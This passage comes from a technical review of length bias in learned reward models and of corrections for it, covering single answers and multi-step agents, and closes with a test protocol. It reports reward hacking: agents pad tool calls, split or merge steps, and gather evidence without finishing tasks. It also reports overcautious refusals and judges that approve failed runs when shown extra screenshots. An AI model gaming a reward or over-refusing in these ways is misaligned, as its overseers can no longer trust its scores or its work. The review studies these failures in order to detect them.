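Checking a correction also requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the scorer's bias. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to procedures with a learned, judge-based reward and added a programmed reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 98 tokens and scored 43.5 on the benchmark with the length reward, compared with 130 tokens and 54.4 in a preliminary run without it. It's unclear from the score alone whether the shorter procedures left out something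 useful or the judge gave the longer ones undeserved credit.

### What happened when corrected scores drove selection and training

Lamparth and colleagues tested a fixed penalty on length during training. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps.

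| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The model before training also scored 56% on TriviaQA, with a stated confidence of 81%, so training without the penalty did no damage.

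Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, because confidence rose as accuracy fell. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for substitution. With the larger penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The team did not test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher caused the change, so the penalty may have damaged written answers in some other way. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

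Miao and colleagues (2025) trained other models with a penalty of the same form, and the remaining reward hacking appeared as overcautious refusals. The side effect of a length penalty may therefore vary with the model and the scorer, which makes it hard to know in advance what to measure.

#### Two published corrections under best-of-N

In a separate experiment, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two corrections on the five learned reward models described earlier. The first, a calibration method from Huang and colleagues, subtracts from each answer's score the average score for answers of that length. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's final internal state that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, then removes that direction before the model computes a score.

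Each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to each chat prompt, first without a correction and then with each correction in turn. The win rates below use AlpacaEval's length control and compare the answers chosen with and without the correction, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
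|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration almost eliminated the pooled correlation, but within prompts it reversed the correlation for all three Skywork models and strengthened the Allen model's tendency to score short answers higher.

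On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the same method had the opposite effect. After calibration, all five models scored longer solutions higher, and in the four newer ones the correlation was stronger than before. The share of correct solutions among those the Allen model chose fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the share for each of the other four changed by 0.6 percentage points or less. Lamparth and colleagues used one standard calibration setting throughout, and tuning it for each reward model might have given better results.

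Removing the internal direction worked better overall, but even the within-prompt correlation can be misleading. For the Allen model, the correction brought that correlation almost to zero, yet the model's choices lost more often than in any other case in the table. Fein and colleagues also report a case in which the rank correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after their correction.

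#### The survey of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none gave enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for Huang and for Fein that finding comes from the re-test above. Another twelve works, including ODIN and the bias-fitting method, reported better policies but did not measure what else had changed. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's outputs.

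The standard is demanding, and a correction that doesn't meet it may still work. Several of these methods produced policies that won more comparisons with shorter answers. But none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the penalty experiment.

### Whether the assumptions survive in a trajectory

The theory and experiments above concern single answers. The first theorem also applies to agents, because a one-step task is a special case of a many-step task. The second should apply too, since it depends only on averages over each policy's outputs. But the corrections rest on assumptions about text that may not hold for a run with many tool calls.

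| Correction | What it assumes | Does it hold for agents? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average score at each length | Long and short outputs are equally good on average | No, on the benchmarks measured | Tested |
| Removing the correlation between score and length | Length carries no information about quality | No, for the same reason | Tested |
| Matching outputs by length | One count captures the effort | Doubtful, because tokens and steps can change separately | Partly tested |
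| Rewriting an output at another length | The content stays the same | Doubtful, because later steps depend on earlier ones | Inferred |
| Averaging log-probability per token | The policy wrote the tokens | Only if tool outputs are left out | Inferred |
| Adding a length limit to the prompt | Someone can state a suitable length | Seldom, because the number of steps depends on what the agent finds | Inferred |
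| Correcting or averaging step scores | The policy can't change what counts as a step | No in written reasoning, and probably not for agents | Tested in reasoning, inferred for agents |

The "tested" labels refer only to the assumption. It is still mostly unknown what happens when a developer trains an agent with the correction anyway.

#### Quality depends on the number of steps

The web-agent runs that Rosset and colleagues analyzed show how badly calibration could go wrong. Given the success rates described earlier, a perfect judge that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure would average 0.06 on the runs that exceeded their step budget and 0.52 on the rest. Subtracting each group's average from the scores gives:

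| Run | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 0.48 |
| Success over budget | 1 | 0.94 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | −0.52 |
| Failure over budget | 0 | −0.06 |

After calibration, a judge that had no length bias gives a bonus of 0.46 for exceeding the budget. Training on these scores would teach the agent to keep going after finishing its task. This effect on training is inferred, although the success rates are real.

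Comparing runs of the same task would help, because it avoids mixing hard tasks with easy ones, but it wouldn't remove the whole problem. In the coding-agent data described earlier, successful runs were longer than failed runs on the same bug, so calibrating within each bug could make an unbiased scorer favor short runs. *Unlocking the Critic* avoids this by estimating the length effect separately for right and wrong answers, but this method needs runs with known outcomes.

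The relation between length and quality can also change during training. *LiteResearcher* (2026) trained a search agent with an outcome reward and no length penalty. Average turns fell from about 30 to 24 and tokens from about 18,000 to 12,000, while average reward rose from 0.42 to 0.70. The agent had mostly stopped repeating futile actions, and the share of runs cut off for length fell from 28% to 2%. A correction fitted to early runs would have treated length largely as a sign of looping, but by the end of training it no longer was.

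The scorer's errors can also change as the agent gets stronger. Andrade and colleagues found that judges did worse when they were weaker than the agent they judged, because they approved more of its failures. A correction fitted to a weak agent's runs may therefore not work for the stronger agent that training produces.

#### Tokens, steps and calls can replace one another

Comparing runs at equal length requires choosing what to count as length. Suppose the three-call run in the film example has 600 tokens of reasoning per call and the nine-call run has 200. Both total 1,800 tokens, so a token-based correction treats them as equally long. A scorer that gives 0.05 for each tool call still favors the padded nine-call run by 0.3.

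Such a correction could even increase padding. Once extra text no longer raises the score, an agent can gain from activity only by making more calls with less reasoning in each. This would be bias substitution from one length-like proxy to another, but it is still an inference.

There is some direct evidence that token and turn counts move separately. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a code-judging agent with feedback that a program could verify, and in one run applied a length penalty continuously. Median response length fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900 and median turns from 10 to 7, while the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. Dividing the medians gives about 1,720 tokens per turn before and 1,840 after, so the agent saved tokens by taking fewer turns rather than shorter ones. Tracking only total tokens would not have revealed that the penalty was reducing how often the agent interacted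 with its environment.

The remedy, as in Kimi's Toggle, was to alternate phases with and without the penalty. When the penalty is on, it applies only to long runs that earn at least 0.9 of raw reward, and only if at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward. Rare successes on hard problems are therefore not penalized.

#### Much of the record comes from tools

Unlike a chat answer, which the policy writes entirely, the record of an agent's run can consist mostly of web pages, files and screenshots. Training normally leaves this material out, as *ABSeeker* (2026) and *Long-MDR* (2026) do for research agents, but the scorer still reads it.

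A length correction, like an effort penalty, must therefore either count tool outputs or leave them out. Counting them penalizes the agent for opening a long page, while leaving them out lets it open useless pages with almost no penalty. No experiment described here compares the two options.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how tool outputs affect a learned judge of computer-use agents. They took 123 runs in which a single screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had succeeded, and always showed the judge that screenshot. When they added other screenshots from the same run, the judge's F1 score fell from 68 to 61. It also approved more failed runs, so the share of its approvals that were correct fell from 56% to 45%. Adding meaningless images that took up the same number of tokens did not lower the F1 score.

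The judge was therefore responding to the content of the extra screenshots. A correction based on token count would treat both kinds of image alike. The test doesn't show that an agent would learn to exploit this, but an agent that visits more screens would automatically give the judge more of the content that made it lenient.

Tool outputs also make it harder to apply the method of Kim and colleagues, which trains the reward model on answers rewritten at a different length. A language model can shorten an agent's reasoning, but deleting a search also deletes results that a later step may use. Rewriting the results would mean inventing what the tool returned.

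#### The agent can change what counts as a step

*ScalePRM* (2025) found that policies trained on learned step scores in written reasoning exploited step boundaries by writing either more steps or fewer. In one set-up, the reward was 40% average step score and 60% overall verdict. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which raised the share of steps marked correct. Under another reward, which had no penalty on steps, solutions collapsed to a single step.

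An agent can also split or merge its tool calls. *Long-MDR* partly prevents this by giving zero reward to any run with more than one tool call in a round, but the agent then can't make independent searches in parallel. It can also still split its work across more rounds.

Even with fixed boundaries, learned step scores can reward activity over completion. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with an outcome reward and a learned judge that scored each turn. After update 30, the judge's score continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before producing a final result, possibly because it had run out of turns.

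The researchers then reduced the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the task types, the agent averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone. On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcomes alone. The step scores seem to have been useful early in training and harmful later, so a test that ended at update 20 would not have revealed the problem.

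*What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's book of practical lessons, describes a similar failure in web agents, which kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only after success stopped this, but a new agent then got no training signal because all its early runs failed. Verma recommends keeping the reward for verified progress and making only the efficiency reward depend on success. For search agents, *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) combines each learned step score with the final outcome and centers the result, to discourage the agent from raising step scores without answering correctly.

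### The closest tests so far

The direct test would be to train agents against a learned reward model that scores whole runs, with and without a length correction, and report how many steps they took. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study of this kind, though two designs come close.

The phone agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) learns from a judge that reads the whole run, including the screen at every step. If the judge considers $N_{\text{nec}}$ sub-goals necessary, the agent reaches $N_{\text{done}}$ of them, and the run takes $T$ steps, the reward is

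$$R = 0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + 0.5\,\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

The second term corrects for length by comparing the number of steps taken with the number of sub-goals the task needed. If each necessary lookup in the film example counts as a sub-goal and each call as a step, the short run scores 1.0 and the padded run 0.67. But the run that makes two calls and guesses wrongly scores 1.08, because the second term exceeds its normal maximum when a run stops early. Capping that term would lower the wrong guess's score to 0.83, which is still higher than the score of the padded run, even though the padded run succeeded. Awarding the term only to successful runs would put the padded run ahead of the wrong guess.

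The correction also depends on what the judge counts as necessary. If the judge wrongly counts the lookups of the two other films as sub-goals, the padded run's reward rises to 0.78. A judge with effort bias could therefore undo part of the correction.

Wan and colleagues trained agents on a learned reward that adds the average step score to a score for the whole run, so extra steps don't raise the total by themselves. The judge also rates how redundant the agent's path was. Averaged over two models and three kinds of desktop task, these agents' success rate on the test tasks was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of agents trained on the benchmark's own programmed checks. The programmed checks measured success for both groups.

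This shows that a learned trajectory scorer with averaged step scores can train a useful agent. It doesn't isolate the effect of a length correction, because the main comparison is with programmed checks rather than with the same scorer using summed step scores.

Their monitoring is worth copying. During training, they scored every run with both the learned judge and the programmed check. For one of the two models, the pass rate rose by 13.7 points under the judge and 9.5 under the check, leaving 4.2 points of the gain unconfirmed. With an older judge, CUAJudge, the gains were 30.1 points under the judge and 5.1 under the check, leaving 25 unconfirmed.

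### A test protocol for agents

A developer can start with best-of-N, which needs no training. The developer runs the starting model on each task many times, then selects the highest-scoring run from the same set under the corrected scorer and under the uncorrected one. Any difference between the selected runs comes from the correction. But best-of-N can only select from behavior the starting model already produces, so a correction that passes should still get a training test.

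To check whether a correction holds over many steps, the developer takes two starting models from different families and trains each one with and without the correction. Tasks, tools, step limits and training length should be the same in all four cases. The uncorrected agents are essential because runs can become shorter without any correction, as they did in *LiteResearcher*. Two starting models are needed because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. Several runs per case would be better still, because accuracy varied widely across the four runs in the penalty experiment.

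The developer then runs all the agents on new tasks and compares the corrected and uncorrected versions on these measures:

| Measure | Warning sign in the corrected agent |
|---|---|
| Success, by a check or judge that training did not use | It falls, especially on tasks that need many steps |
| Steps | They fall mainly because the agent gives up sooner |
| Tool calls | They rise while the total number of tokens falls |
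| Tokens the agent writes per step | They rise as steps fall, which suggests that it is merging steps |
| Evidence gathered | It falls while success holds, which suggests lucky or remembered answers |
| Stated confidence | It rises relative to accuracy |

The developer should count tokens in tool outputs separately, so that tokens per step reflects only what the agent wrote. To measure the evidence an agent gathered, the developer can list the facts each answer requires and count how many appear in the tool outputs. On open-ended tasks, people should grade at least a sample of the results, preferably without seeing how many steps the agent took.

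*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search make agents more overconfident. It suggests this happens because a search nearly always returns something, whereas a code runner can return an error, and the agent may take having searched as proof that it has the answer. An agent that searches less after a correction might therefore become less confident for good reason, or it might skip the search and stay just as confident. Comparing its confidence with both its accuracy and its evidence distinguishes these two cases.

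If success falls, Lamparth and colleagues propose repeating the test with the correction at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If a weaker version does better than leaving the scores uncorrected, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed information about quality that the scorer could get only from length.

The developer should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but under the standard training formula it has the same effect as doubling β. The agent then stays closer to its starting model, and its output may look less padded for that reason alone. Ordinary GRPO cancels this scaling when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but PPO may not.
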